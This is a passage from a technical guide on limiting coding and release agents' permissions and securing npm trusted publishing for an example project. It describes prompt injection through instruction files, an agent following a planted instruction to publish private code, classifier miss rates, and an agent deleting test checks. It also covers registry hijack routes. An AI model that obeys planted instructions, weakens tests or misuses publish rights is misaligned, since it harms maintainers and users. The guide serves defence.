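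| AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md | Mislead every later session | Neither |
| .claude and .mcp.json; .codex and .agents | Loosen the agent's permissions or add a tool | Claude Code for the first two, Codex for the others |

The Claude Code entries come from Anthropic's list of protected paths, and the Codex entries come from Vaughan (2026). *Codex CLI Permission Profiles* reports that .git, .agents and .codex stay read-only even in a workspace the agent can edit. Since a commit writes to .git, a Codex agent will probably have to ask permission before committing.

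In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier rather than a person decides whether to allow changes to protected paths. It also checks commits and pushes, and by default it blocks workflow changes that would send a secret to a new destination and configuration changes that would widen what a deployment publishes. A hostile change to a build script could look much more ordinary than either of these.

Claude Code lets the agent edit ordinary files in the working folder without review, and its list of protected paths does not include CLAUDE.md. The classifier reads that file when it judges later actions, so one bad edit might mislead both the agent and the classifier.

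An attacker can use an instruction file to make an agent request excessive permissions. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by using a language model to translate the file into a list of permissions, then removing one permission at a time and running the task in the tighter sandbox. If the result still passes the functional tests, the permission was unnecessary and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious. When a pull request adds a line such as "the agent needs access to the home folder", a maintainer can do a rough version by hand by running a typical task without that access and checking whether it fails.

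Extending GitHub's code-owner rule from the workflow folder to all these paths is the reliable way to require review. Every dependency update changes package.json or the lock file, so all the agent's dependency updates will wait for a maintainer. These reviews are the most tedious part of the arrangement but the hardest to justify dropping, because a bad dependency can reach users without anyone changing the project's own code.

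### What the products allow by default

From August 14, 2026, Claude Code started new sessions in auto mode on most individual and team plans. Later that year, it did the same for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. The Codex defaults below come from OpenAI's *permission modes* and *Agent approvals & security*. The two GitHub rows come from GitHub's own descriptions of assisted permissions and Agentic Workflows.

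| Product | Runs unasked | Needs approval | Impossible without changing a setting or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in auto mode | Reading files; most edits in the working folder; installing declared dependencies; pushing to any ordinary branch, including main | The classifier decides on most other commands, and a user's specific permission can lift many of its blocks | Whatever a deny rule or GitHub's branch rules forbid |
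| Codex | Reading files, editing the workspace, running local commands in the sandbox | Network access, work outside the workspace, connector calls marked as destructive | Nothing that a user cannot approve |
| GitHub Copilot with assisted permissions | Commands, file paths and web addresses that a model judges clearly safe | Everything else | Nothing beyond the limits on the user's own access |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Reading the repository and proposing actions, in a sandbox behind a firewall | Another job scans proposed changes for threats before applying them | Direct writes to the repository |

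Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, but by default it lets the agent push commits straight to the main branch. Unreviewed code can still reach main if the repository accepts direct pushes. A GitHub branch rule can block such pushes for every agent. A project can also add a rule that makes Claude Code ask before any push, though whether it triggers depends on how the command is worded.

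When a coding agent runs in a pipeline, nobody is there to approve its actions. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in Manual mode, which denies any action that needs approval and has not received it, unless the project chooses another mode. Anthropic also offers a mode for pipelines called dontAsk, which allows only read-only actions and actions on a prepared list. That mode would suit the nightly lantern-csv agent. A repository's settings files cannot start Claude Code in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks, so a pull request cannot loosen the agent's permissions that way.

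Both companies have moved towards letting a model answer permission requests, and Anthropic's data show why. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and their refusal rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own code. Even so, the gap is wide enough to show that constant prompting is a poor safeguard.

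This does not show that the classifier is good enough to guard a release. It missed 11% of those commands, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it against deliberate attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company. A separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned found no successful prompt injection in 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average with no permission checks, so most of the protection came from the models. In the same test, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 5.83% of the time with automatic review and 19.03% with full access. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

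### Choosing the limits

When asked to list the permissions a coding agent needs for a task, leading models often leave out necessary files and also grant access to sensitive ones that the task doesn't need. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* found this on 120 terminal tasks, for which each model listed the files it would need to read, write or execute. Human reviewers had checked the correct permissions, and programs tested whether the task succeeded and whether an attack did. With longer reasoning, each model erred more consistently in its own direction, granting either too much access or too little.

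Having the model first walk through the task and list everything it might need, then check each entry for relevance and sensitivity, raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict. It also lowered the success of attacks on every model. An agent's draft is therefore a reasonable starting point if someone runs the task under it and reviews the sensitive entries.

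A task may also have no single smallest list of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph and 3.2% of Google tasks, at least two minimal sets of permissions were sufficient, and each allowed operations that the other did not. Severity ratings don't always settle the choice, since Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one permission that reaches 355 endpoints and another that reaches 11. Lantern-csv has a similar choice, because its agent could push branches to the main repository, or push to a copy under a separate account and propose changes from there, as an outside contributor would. The second option needs another account and another token, but a hijacked agent could not write to the main repository.

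Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa would let the permissions vary during the work. In their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within limits that its owner sets. Each loan expires, and each one draws on a budget at a rate that rises with the power and danger of what the agent holds:

cost per minute = s × the sum of (h × w) over all borrowed permissions

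Here w is the power of a permission, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and grows with repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1.5 if the session already meets one of the three conditions in the Rule of Two, and 3 if it meets two. The system refuses any request that would make the session meet all three. A condition still counts after the permission that caused it has expired, because the agent may remember what it read.

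In one worked example, an agent that has read public issues (one condition, so s is 1.5) has to fix a failing build. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository adds the outside channel, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that holds both permissions for 20 minutes uses 240 units. One that reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six at a slightly higher rate, and then gives up both permissions uses 93.

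In a second example, the agent tries to follow a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It gets temporary read access to eight private repositories, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its budget runs short. The system blocks it from publishing anything, and the owner sees one request for 22 more repositories instead of 22 separate prompts.

These figures come from a short simulation whose parameters were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are not evidence that it works. As with the route table, the guarantee holds only if every way the agent can act passes through the system that issues the permissions. The budget would not cover a forgotten token on a shared server. The budget also limits how long an agent holds a power, but publishing a harmful version takes seconds. The paper therefore recommends that powers whose misuse nobody can undo be forbidden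 or need approval for each use. Coding agents should be forbidden to publish.

The proposal also assumes that an agent will choose lower-cost options if it can see their costs, and the ToolPrivBench experiment tested part of that assumption. In one condition, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues added a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to every tool description but enforced no limits. The label cut the share of scenarios in which Qwen3.5-397B took a powerful tool before trying the ordinary ones from 38.4% to 19.1%. A label in the same format giving an irrelevant response time did not lower the share for any model.

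Mostly, though, the labels only delayed the misuse. Qwen3.5-397B tried all three ordinary tools, and after each had failed once, it used the powerful one. With the labels, it finished 21.5% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Adding the written instruction raised the figure to 51.1%, the best result of any model that had started with a serious problem. Labels take little effort to add and are worth using, but even with the instruction, nearly half of the tasks still went wrong or unfinished with no attacker present.

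### What tight limits cost

In the ToolPrivBench experiment, the label and the instruction together lowered the share of completed tasks by less than six percentage points, or raised it, on seven of the eight models. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose completion rate fell from 82.0% to 53.9%. After its first error, it often called tools that did not exist. These results are some evidence against developers' common objection that an agent with narrow permissions keeps failing. However, the label and the instruction were only signals, and an enforced limit could lower completion more, although Goel's fixed list of tools led to just one fewer successful task in ten runs.

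Few figures are available on false denials. OpenAI reports that in one set of Codex sessions, 720 actions crossed the sandbox boundary and would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automatic reviewer rejected seven of them. In four cases the agent found a safer way to continue, and in three it stopped to ask, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. OpenAI does not say how many of the seven rejections were mistakes. Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, saw a denial in about 10% of sessions, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken denials.

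A more serious form of the objection is that a limit blocking ordinary work all day probably makes a project less safe, because someone will remove it and the useful limits along with it. OpenAI found that the restrictions in its default mode frustrated users, who then switched to full access. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules to let shell commands through.

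For lantern-csv, this supports setting a few hard limits and giving the agent plenty of freedom within them. The agent can edit any source file and run any test in its sandbox without asking. It cannot access a publish credential, merge into main or change a workflow file, and a bug fix almost never requires any of these.

The maintainers can measure how much the limits hinder the agent. Boundary-Bench, the framework in *Permission Denied* (2026), runs an existing set of coding tasks under progressively stricter limits on network, files and system privileges, and compares success and expense with an unrestricted run. A small project could do the same with ten bugs it has already fixed, running the agent on each with and without the new limits. The maintainers can then check the log of blocked commands to see which limits got in the way of legitimate work, and loosen those.

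## Giving the right to publish to the pipeline instead of the agent

Lantern-csv's agents can now do their work without a publish credential, but the project still has to upload 20 versions a month. A maintainer could upload them from a laptop, but that would be tedious and would leave the credential on a machine full of other software. A better option is to give the right to publish to one small job in the release pipeline, and let that job hold it only while it runs. Without the credential, the release agent can still write the changelog, open the version pull request, watch the pipeline and report failures.

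### Why the agent should hold no publish credential

In June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. Lending an agent a publish credential for even five minutes would therefore be dangerous.

Any program an agent starts can usually read whatever the agent can, so the danger isn't limited to the agent's own mistakes. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary on an attack in August 2026, describes a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that used this kind of access. It began in keyv, a popular caching library, and collected npm tokens from the machines of people who installed the infected version. It then used the tokens to publish infected versions of its victims' own packages, reaching more than 1,280 packages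 within hours. Many of the tokens were on machines that build software automatically, so pipelines shouldn't store npm tokens either.

Removing stored tokens would not have prevented the attack on keyv itself. The attacker took over the GitHub account behind the library, pushed malicious code to the main branch and made a release, which the project's own pipeline published. Once a pipeline has the right to publish, the project's safety depends on who can change or start the release workflow.

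### How the registry recognises a workflow

npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025, when GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it. A maintainer enters a repository and a workflow file in the package's settings on npm. Datadog Security Labs describes the entry as a policy on who may publish what, and from where. Each release then goes through five steps:

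1. A job with the permission "id-token: write" starts on GitHub, and npm's command-line tool asks GitHub for an identity token addressed to npm's registry.
2. GitHub signs a token that names the repository, its owner, the workflow, the branch or tag, the commit and, if the job uses one, the environment.
3. The tool sends the token to npm, which checks the signature and compares the owner, repository, workflow file and environment with the package's settings. If the maintainer left the environment blank, npm does not check it.
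4. If everything matches, npm returns a publish credential that expires within minutes.
5. The tool uploads the package, and npm checks that the settings allow this kind of upload.

npm does not compare the branch, the person who started the workflow or the other programs that ran in the job. It has no information about whether anyone reviewed the code.

When trusted publishing launched, GitHub said that nobody could exfiltrate or reuse its credentials, and npm's documentation still says that nobody can extract them. The theft of TanStack's identity token showed that these claims are too strong. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for software builds, explains that the attacker's code ran in a job with "id-token: write" and bypassed the release workflow's conditions for publishing by publishing directly to npm. Making a credential expire in minutes prevents someone who finds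 it in a log next week from using it, but doesn't stop code already running in the job from using it immediately.

### Splitting the pipeline into two jobs

npm's sample workflow does everything in a single job, which can request identity tokens throughout. Any dependency whose code runs during the build or the tests can therefore get a token that npm accepts. Even a small JavaScript project may have hundreds of indirect dependencies, and nobody has read them all.

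Lantern-csv can avoid this with two jobs. The build job runs all the code from the repository and its dependencies, with read-only access. The publish job downloads the finished package file and uploads it to npm, without running repository code or an agent or restoring a cache. On GitHub's own machines, each job starts in a clean environment, so a program that the build leaves running cannot carry over into the publish job.

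```yaml
name: release
on:
  push:
    tags: ['v*']                  # only maintainers can create these tags

permissions: {}                   # no access unless a job asks for it

jobs:
  build:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest        # a clean GitHub machine
    permissions:
      contents: read              # fetch the code, change nothing
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
        with:
          persist-credentials: false    # leave no repository token on disk
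      - uses: actions/setup-node@v6
        with:
          node-version: '24'
          package-manager-cache: false  # no shared cache
      - run: npm ci               # install the versions in the lock file
      - run: npm run build
      - run: npm test
      - run: npm pack             # make the package file
      - uses: actions/upload-artifact@v6
        with:
          name: package
          path: lantern-csv-*.tgz

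  publish:
    needs: build                  # start only if the build succeeds
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm-release      # only version tags may use it
    permissions:
      id-token: write             # request a signed identity token
    steps:
      - uses: actions/setup-node@v6
        with:
          node-version: '24'
          package-manager-cache: false
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v7
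        with:
          name: package
          path: incoming          # keep the file away from npm's settings
      - run: npm stage publish --ignore-scripts ./incoming/*.tgz
```

The line "permissions: {}" in a workflow file removes every permission from GITHUB_TOKEN, whatever the repository's default, so a job has only the permissions it lists for itself. New repositories start with read-only tokens, but many older ones still give workflows broad write access they don't need, as GitHub explained when it released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends minimum permissions.

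The build job's "contents: read" permission lets it fetch the code but not push a commit, create a tag or change a GitHub release. The publish job doesn't have this permission because it never fetches the repository.

The permission "id-token: write" lets a job request signed tokens from GitHub that state the job's identity. Despite its name, it does not let the job write to the repository. Every step in the job can request these tokens, whether it is the npm command, a ready-made action or a script, and GitHub offers no way to limit the permission to one step. The job can also request tokens addressed to other services, so if lantern-csv let the same workflow sign in to a cloud provider, code in this job could do that too. The permission therefore belongs only in the publish job. Setting it at the top of the workflow file would also give it to the build job.

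A workflow's permissions block does not limit access to the cache. GitHub's caching action authenticates through an internal mechanism instead of GITHUB_TOKEN, according to a copy of its documentation hosted by Libre-Chip, an open-source hardware project. A release job therefore has to avoid restoring anything from the cache. GitHub limited writes to the cache in June 2026 but did not change restores, so a release job that uses the main branch's cache still receives whatever a scheduled agent stored there. In September GitHub also added a cache-mode setting to control access to the cache.

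The publish job still runs two actions, and a compromised version of either could steal the identity token. Since October 2026, a project can create a lock file for its workflows that records the exact commit of each action and of any actions it depends on. The workflow keeps its readable "v6" labels, but GitHub runs the recorded commits even if someone moves the labels (GitHub (2026)). An administrator can require the lock file, and Dependabot, GitHub's update tool, refreshes an action's entry in the same pull request that updates the action.

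A maintainer could easily put an agent in the publish job by accident, for example by adding a step there to write the release notes. Agentic Workflows makes such steps easier to add, but Rojas notes that it produces an ordinary Actions file. Maintainers can therefore check it for `id-token: write`, as they would any other workflow. An agent that writes release notes should have its own job with read-only access.

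Splitting the jobs protects the credential but not the package's contents. A malicious dependency can still alter the file during the build, and the publish job will upload the altered file. The example uses "npm stage publish", so the file waits in npm's queue for a maintainer to approve it.

### Limiting trust to release tags

The Red Hat attacker used a maintainer's compromised account to push a counterfeit workflow to short-lived branches, and npm accepted the workflow's identity tokens. The attacker did not need to change the real release workflow, and the rules protecting the main branch did not apply. According to *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026), npm accepted the tokens because it trusts a workflow's file name on any branch. An agent that can push branches and edit workflow files could do the same.

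Many projects leave the environment field blank in their npm settings, though filling it in would have blocked these attacks, according to Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026), a post on a developer's blog. The environment is the only part of the workflow's identity that a GitHub project can leave blank. Lantern-csv sets it to "npm-release", and its maintainers configure GitHub to let only tags that begin with "v" use that environment. If a counterfeit workflow on another branch names the environment, GitHub refuses to run the job. If it doesn't, the job runs but npm rejects its token.

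The environment adds a second separation between the two jobs. npm checks the workflow's file name but not the job, so if someone gave the build job "id-token: write" by mistake, its tokens would match the file name. npm would still reject them because they would not name the environment.

Besides filling in the field on npm, a maintainer has to set the tag rule before the workflow first runs, because if the workflow names an environment that doesn't exist, GitHub creates one with no restrictions. The arrangement also depends on restricting who can create version tags. GitHub runs the workflow file from the tagged commit, so anyone who can create such a tag can attach it to a commit with a fake workflow.

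None of this stops an attacker who controls a full-rights maintainer's account. In September 2026 someone used a maintainer's account to change a small package's release workflow so that any push to the main branch started a release. The malicious version was the default for about 35 minutes. The security company CloudSEK concluded that for this package "push access was publish access" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*). A tag rule would have added a step for the attacker, but the separate login for approval on npm would have been a much greater obstacle.

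### What npm allows each workflow to do

npm calls each entry in a package's settings a trusted publisher configuration. A package can have up to ten of them, and each one has its own repository, workflow, environment and permitted actions.

| Action | Setting for a new configuration | What the workflow can do with it | lantern-csv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage a version | Always on | Put a version in the queue for a maintainer | On |
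| Publish directly | Off; optional | Make a new version public at once, under any distribution tag | Off |
| Manage distribution tags | Off; optional | Point "latest" or any other tag at a version that is already public | Off |

If the configuration for a workflow allows only staging, npm rejects an ordinary "npm publish" from it, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) explains. A hijacked agent that can start the workflow can then do little more than fill the queue with unwanted versions. So lantern-csv can let its release agent start the beta workflow again, as long as that workflow only stages.

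Permission to manage distribution tags became available on September 30, 2026. Before then, projects that had otherwise given up tokens often kept one just to move tags after a release, according to GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026). The new permission can undermine an approval. Suppose a maintainer approves a beta after a quick look because only volunteers will install it. A workflow with this permission could then point "latest" at that beta, and everyone would receive it without further approval. It could also point "latest" at an old version with a known security flaw. Because lantern-csv releases only four stable versions a month, a maintainer moves the tags by hand to avoid this risk.

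According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, npm authorises an upload if the token matches any one configuration, and no configuration restricts another. Suppose the maintainers add an entry for the release workflow that requires an environment and allows only staging, but leave an older entry for the same file that has no environment and allows direct publishing. Until they delete the older entry, the release workflow can still publish directly, and so can a counterfeit copy of it on any branch.

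Older entries are often more permissive because configurations from before May 20, 2026 kept permission to publish directly, so that existing workflows would keep working. The connection left over from lantern-csv's trial last year was one of these.

npm also keeps accepting ordinary tokens after a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, unless the maintainer chooses "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens" in the package's publishing settings. Plate found this gap at Cline. According to The Hacker News (2026), the limits that npm put on tokens that skip 2FA in the summer of 2026 also cover trusted publisher settings, so a thief can no longer use a leaked token to create a trusted publisher.

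### Keeping a beta workflow away from "latest"

The maintainers would like the pipeline to publish lantern-csv's betas without waiting for anyone. npm cannot currently allow this while preventing the workflow from publishing under "latest", because no setting ties a configuration to a distribution tag. Permission to publish directly covers any tag, and a publishing command that names no tag uses "latest". Switching off the permission to manage tags doesn't help, because that permission applies only to versions that are already public, while "npm publish" attaches a tag during the upload.

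Hardcoding "--tag beta" in the workflow's publish command stops an agent that can only start the workflow from publishing a stable release, but it doesn't stop code that gets into the publish job or a person who edits the workflow file. A small publish job and required review of workflow changes make both difficult, and some maintainers will reasonably accept the remaining risk. But the project's own workflow file is then the only barrier, because npm would still accept a stable version from that workflow. Cline's nightly tokens similarly allowed a thief to publish stable versions.

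Fixing the tag also doesn't control which version ranges a release matches. If "latest" is already version 3, a project that accepts any version 2 of lantern-csv can still receive a new upload numbered 2.9.9, even if it is tagged "beta". npm excludes pre-release versions such as 2.9.9-beta.1 from such ranges, so the workflow should refuse to publish a version without a beta suffix.

Trusted publisher settings belong to one package, so npm can enforce separate rules for betas if they have their own package. The maintainers could publish betas as "lantern-csv-beta" with direct publishing on, and allow only staging for the main package. A hijacked beta workflow could then harm only the people who had chosen the beta package. The volunteers would have to switch to the new name, but npm lets them install it under the old one, so their code need not change. If the maintainers don't want to look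 after a second package, they can stage the betas too and approve each one.

### The repository-name flaw of October 2026

Trusted publishing is only as reliable as the registry's comparison, and npm's had a serious flaw until October 2026. When someone renames or deletes a GitHub account or repository, another person can sometimes register the old name. GitHub therefore gives each account and repository a permanent number and includes both numbers in every identity token. npm ignored the numbers and compared only the names until a version had been published from the repository, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

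Suppose the maintainers of lantern-csv set up trusted publishing while the repository belonged to an account called "lantern-dev", never completed a release that way, and later renamed the account. A stranger could then register "lantern-dev", create a repository called "lantern-csv" in it, and add a workflow with the file name configured on npm. GitHub would sign an accurate token for the stranger's workflow. Because the names matched, npm would return a credential for the real package, and the stranger would not have had to steal anything.

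Bloom Security found the flaw and carried out the whole attack on its own packages and repositories. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* reported that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over 10 million downloads in total and more than a million a month. That averages several hundred downloads a month per package, so most were small. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' names when their owner's account disappears, but Bloom researcher Golan Myers said the count included only names an attacker could claim.

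Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous because they install packages that nobody has looked at. In its data from dozens of organisations, agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and nearly 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that Bloom also blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. The installation figures come from a company that sells security and don't show how many of those packages were harmful, but they suggest that obscure packages reach more machines than their maintainers might expect.

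Bloom reported the flaw through GitHub's bug bounty programme on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it on June 9. Bloom says GitHub last replied on July 8 and did not answer six later messages. GitHub announced a fix on October 2, almost four months after the report, which was a long time to apply a known remedy to npm. It had already recognised the same weakness in April, when it described how the new owner of a recycled name might gain access to someone else's cloud services and added the permanent numbers to the part of the token that cloud providers check (GitHub, 2026).

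Under the fix, a new configuration expires unless it completes a successful publish within two days. The first successful publish ties it to the repository's permanent identity. To replace an expired configuration, a maintainer has to delete it and create another. npm also began to reject identity tokens from workflows started by issue comments. It already rejected tokens from workflows triggered by pull_request_target, which lets an outsider's pull request start a workflow with the project's own privileges.

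Myers said nobody knows whether an attacker used the flaw. GitHub did not say whether configurations that published before the change were tied to permanent identities. Myers's description implies that the first publish tied them, but a maintainer whose repository has moved shouldn't rely on that. Bloom says npm's connection with GitLab has the same weakness. GitHub's statement mentions "project" names, which is GitLab's term, so the two-day limit probably covers GitLab as well. Bloom has not published the list of exposed packages, and users who want to check a package have to see whether its provenance names the repository they expect.

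### How PyPI and crates.io differ

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, two years before npm, and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025. Both use the same exchange as npm and compare the same fields.

| | npm | PyPI | crates.io |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields the registry compares | Repository, workflow file, optional environment | The same | The same |
| Protection against a recycled account name | Permanent identity, fixed at the first publish | The owner's permanent number, recorded at setup | The owner's permanent number, recorded at setup |
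| Life of the publish credential | Minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| What marks a version as a beta | Distribution tag, and usually the version number | Version number | Version number |

PyPI and crates.io would have refused the stranger in the lantern-dev example because anyone who registers an abandoned account name gets a new account number, which doesn't match the one the registry recorded when the maintainer set up the connection. This protection starts immediately and needs no two-day limit. npm's new rule ties the configuration to the repository as well as its owner, but it does so later.

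Python's and Rust's standard installers normally skip versions numbered as pre-releases, so the version number serves the same purpose as npm's "beta" tag. A workflow can check the number before it uploads, but neither language's registry has a setting that limits a trusted publisher to pre-releases. A Python or Rust project that wants this limit would also need a separate package for its betas.

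### Moving lantern-csv to trusted publishing

Lantern-csv has to stop releasing from its old server, because npm accepts identity tokens only from machines that GitHub, GitLab or CircleCI provides. The server can still run tests in a separate workflow, as long as the release uses no files from the server. A project that must release from its own machines could use a token that can only stage versions, a type GitHub introduced in September 2026.

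The two-day limit affects the timing. The project makes about one stable release a week, so if the maintainers set up the connection on a quiet afternoon, it will probably expire unused. They should create it on the day of a release and work in this order:

1. Create the "npm-release" environment on GitHub and allow only version tags to use it.
2. Remove the stored npm token from the release workflow. npm's tool tries trusted publishing first and then falls back to an ordinary token, so a successful upload with the token still in place could hide a faulty connection.
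3. Add the connection on npm with the repository, the workflow file, the environment and staging only. npm doesn't check the entries until the first upload, and it treats capital letters as significant. The repository address in package.json must also match.
4. Push the version tag, and approve the staged version within two days. npm's documentation doesn't explain whether staging alone counts as the first successful publish, so a maintainer should check on the third day that the connection still works.
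5. Choose the setting that disallows tokens, revoke the old token, and confirm with "npm whoami" that npm rejects it.
6. Run "npm trust list" and delete every connection that the project doesn't use.

Whenever the maintainers rename or transfer the repository, they should run the last command again, and delete and re-create any connection that points to the old name. Before deleting the repository, they should remove its connections.

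## Recording an operator attestation before the release

Trusted publishing lets npm verify that lantern-csv's own workflow uploaded a version, but not that a maintainer wanted it released. When maintainers published by hand, typing the command was at least a sign of intent. That sign is missing when an agent picks the commit, proposes the version number and starts the pipeline, but the operator can supply it by writing an attestation before the release. If the agent then releases a later commit than the one whose test results the operator read, a short program can detect the mismatch.

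An operator who writes the statement after the tests finish can fit the exceptions to whatever failed. For a similar reason, medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they have any results. An early statement also gives investigators a record to compare with the agent's later actions.

### OpenClaw's three identities

The OpenClaw project, whose open-source agent Cline's attacker installed on users' machines, uses agents for its own releases. A third-party copy of some of its older instructions for release agents covers a normal release from start to finish and requires the agent to ask permission before publishing anything. The record of changes in OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* covers 17,675 pull requests and commits, more than any operator could have read. An operator can therefore vouch for the evidence about such a release, but not for every line in the release.

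OpenClaw's *Release policy* keeps three identities apart, and fixes each one to an exact commit.

| Identity | What it covers | Why it is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The source code and the package files proposed for release | Everyone has to test and publish the same thing |
| Qualification | The tests, scripts and workflows that check the candidate, taken from the candidate's own commit | Tests from a newer main branch might check features the candidate lacks |
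| Tooling | The programs that record the attestation, judge the results and publish, taken from the trusted main branch or a protected tag | A candidate must not be able to change the rules for passing |

The separation also determines how much work a repair causes. Fixing a faulty test changes the candidate commit, so the project needs new test results, but a maintainer can fix the tooling without changing the candidate or its finished files.

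Independent tooling does not protect the tests, because they come from the candidate's commit. A coding agent that removes an awkward check from a test file also weakens the evidence for the release. The tooling can detect that a required group of tests is missing, but probably not that a test with the right name no longer checks much, so people still have to review changes to tests.

### The admission artifact

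OpenClaw's *Full Release Validation* and the release policy describe what happens before any test runs:

1. The person or agent running the release starts a helper program. It receives the candidate's commit, the tooling's commit, a private request file, and a choice of packages and distribution tag.
2. The helper checks that GitHub can supply exactly that candidate by fetching it into an empty temporary repository.
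3. The trusted tooling records the reviewed operator attestation, all the inputs and the list of planned tests in an admission artifact, a file that nobody can change afterwards.
4. The helper creates a fixed reference to the candidate and starts the tests from it. The run stops before launching any tests if the commit is not the expected one.

The last step is necessary because GitHub starts workflows from a branch or tag, not a bare commit, and a branch can move between the request and the run.

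Admission records that a person asked for this release under these conditions. The tests still have to pass, and people still have to approve the publication separately. According to OpenClaw's *Top-level stages*, a passing decision on the product tests does not authorise publication, because the package files also have to pass their own checks. If someone interrupts the helper after admission and resumes it before the tests start, it checks again that the signer still has the authority to sign, so a maintainer who has lost that authority cannot start the run with an old signature.

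The release policy does not list the attestation's fields, and the documented command reads the request from a private file. The policy does list the fields for one kind of exception, which gives some idea of the detail OpenClaw expects. When the registry refuses to authenticate a plugin upload during a beta release, the operator can postpone the plugin but must give the package name, the version, the source commit, a reason and a link to the original failed job. The only valid reasons are two specific authentication errors. A person then approves a receipt that ties the exception to that release, and the final report still shows the failure. Stable releases cannot use this exception.

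Exceptions for failed tests follow stricter rules. OpenClaw's *Evidence to keep* describes a waiver list in the trusted tooling that is empty by default. Each row names one version, one job and a reason, and another person reviews it as a code change. Only tests that depend on live outside services or on Telegram qualify, and the failed test stays in the record as a failure. A maintainer has to add the waiver to the tooling that admits and judges the run, because changing the tooling at publication time does not help a run that has already failed. OpenClaw's *Full release validation* requires an operator who wants to leave a test out to declare the omission in the initial request.

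OpenClaw's older agent instructions let an operator waive the full set of tests for a beta. Under the current rules, no statement by an operator can make a failed validation publishable. This limit is sensible because operators would be most tempted to override the tests when the tests had found a real problem.

The meaning of "all required tests passed" has changed too. In an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Dispatch a validation run*, failed installation and upgrade tests on Windows and macOS did not block a release, but now they do. A statement that the required tests passed is therefore ambiguous unless it identifies the version of the rules. OpenClaw's admission artifact does this by pinning the tooling's commit.

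### An attestation for lantern-csv

For lantern-csv, a signed Git tag is enough to record the attestation. A maintainer already pushes a version tag for each of the four stable releases a month, and can put the attestation in the tag's message and sign the tag. The signature covers both the message and the identifier of the tagged commit.

The attestation cannot go in the commit it describes, because Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents, and adding the file would change the identifier. Specsmith, a small Python project, similarly keeps the receipt it writes after publication outside the tagged code.

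This invented example illustrates what the operator might sign:

```json
{
  "schema": 1,
  "package": "lantern-csv",
  "version": "3.3.0",
  "commit": "4be1c0d2a97f5e3386d1f0b7c25a9e8846f3d10b",
  "distribution_tag": "latest",
  "operator": "maintainer-2",
  "prepared_by": "lantern-release-agent",
  "evidence": {
    "test_run": 18446201937,
    "test_report_sha256": "9c41e7d05ab2f8636e1d94c70fb3a52871c6de09b4f27a358d10ce96a3f5b7e2",
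    "operator_checks": [
      "Read every change to package.json and the lock file",
      "Opened three sample tables with the test build"
    ]
  },
  "exceptions": [
    {
      "test": "windows-long-paths",
      "reason": "The test machine's settings cause the failure, not the library",
      "issue": 412
    }
  ],
  "signed_at": "2026-12-01T10:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-03T10:00:00Z"
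}
```

The release agent can fill in almost all of this. The operator writes the "operator_checks" entries, which should describe only what that person did. For example, a busy maintainer can honestly write "Read every change to package.json and the lock file", which is more specific than "reviewed the release".

The field "test_report_sha256" contains a digest, a fingerprint of the test report. If anyone alters the report, its digest changes. A project can also have its pipeline sign the test results. dfetch's *Verify release integrity* describes a signed record, separate from the build provenance, that the full test suite passed on one exact source archive. An attestation that points to such a record relies less on the operator's reading of a log.

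The example has no digest for the package file because the release pipeline has not built it yet. The maintainer who later approves the staged version vouches for the exact file. Since lantern-csv has three maintainers, one can sign the attestation and another can approve the file.

### When the pipeline refuses to publish

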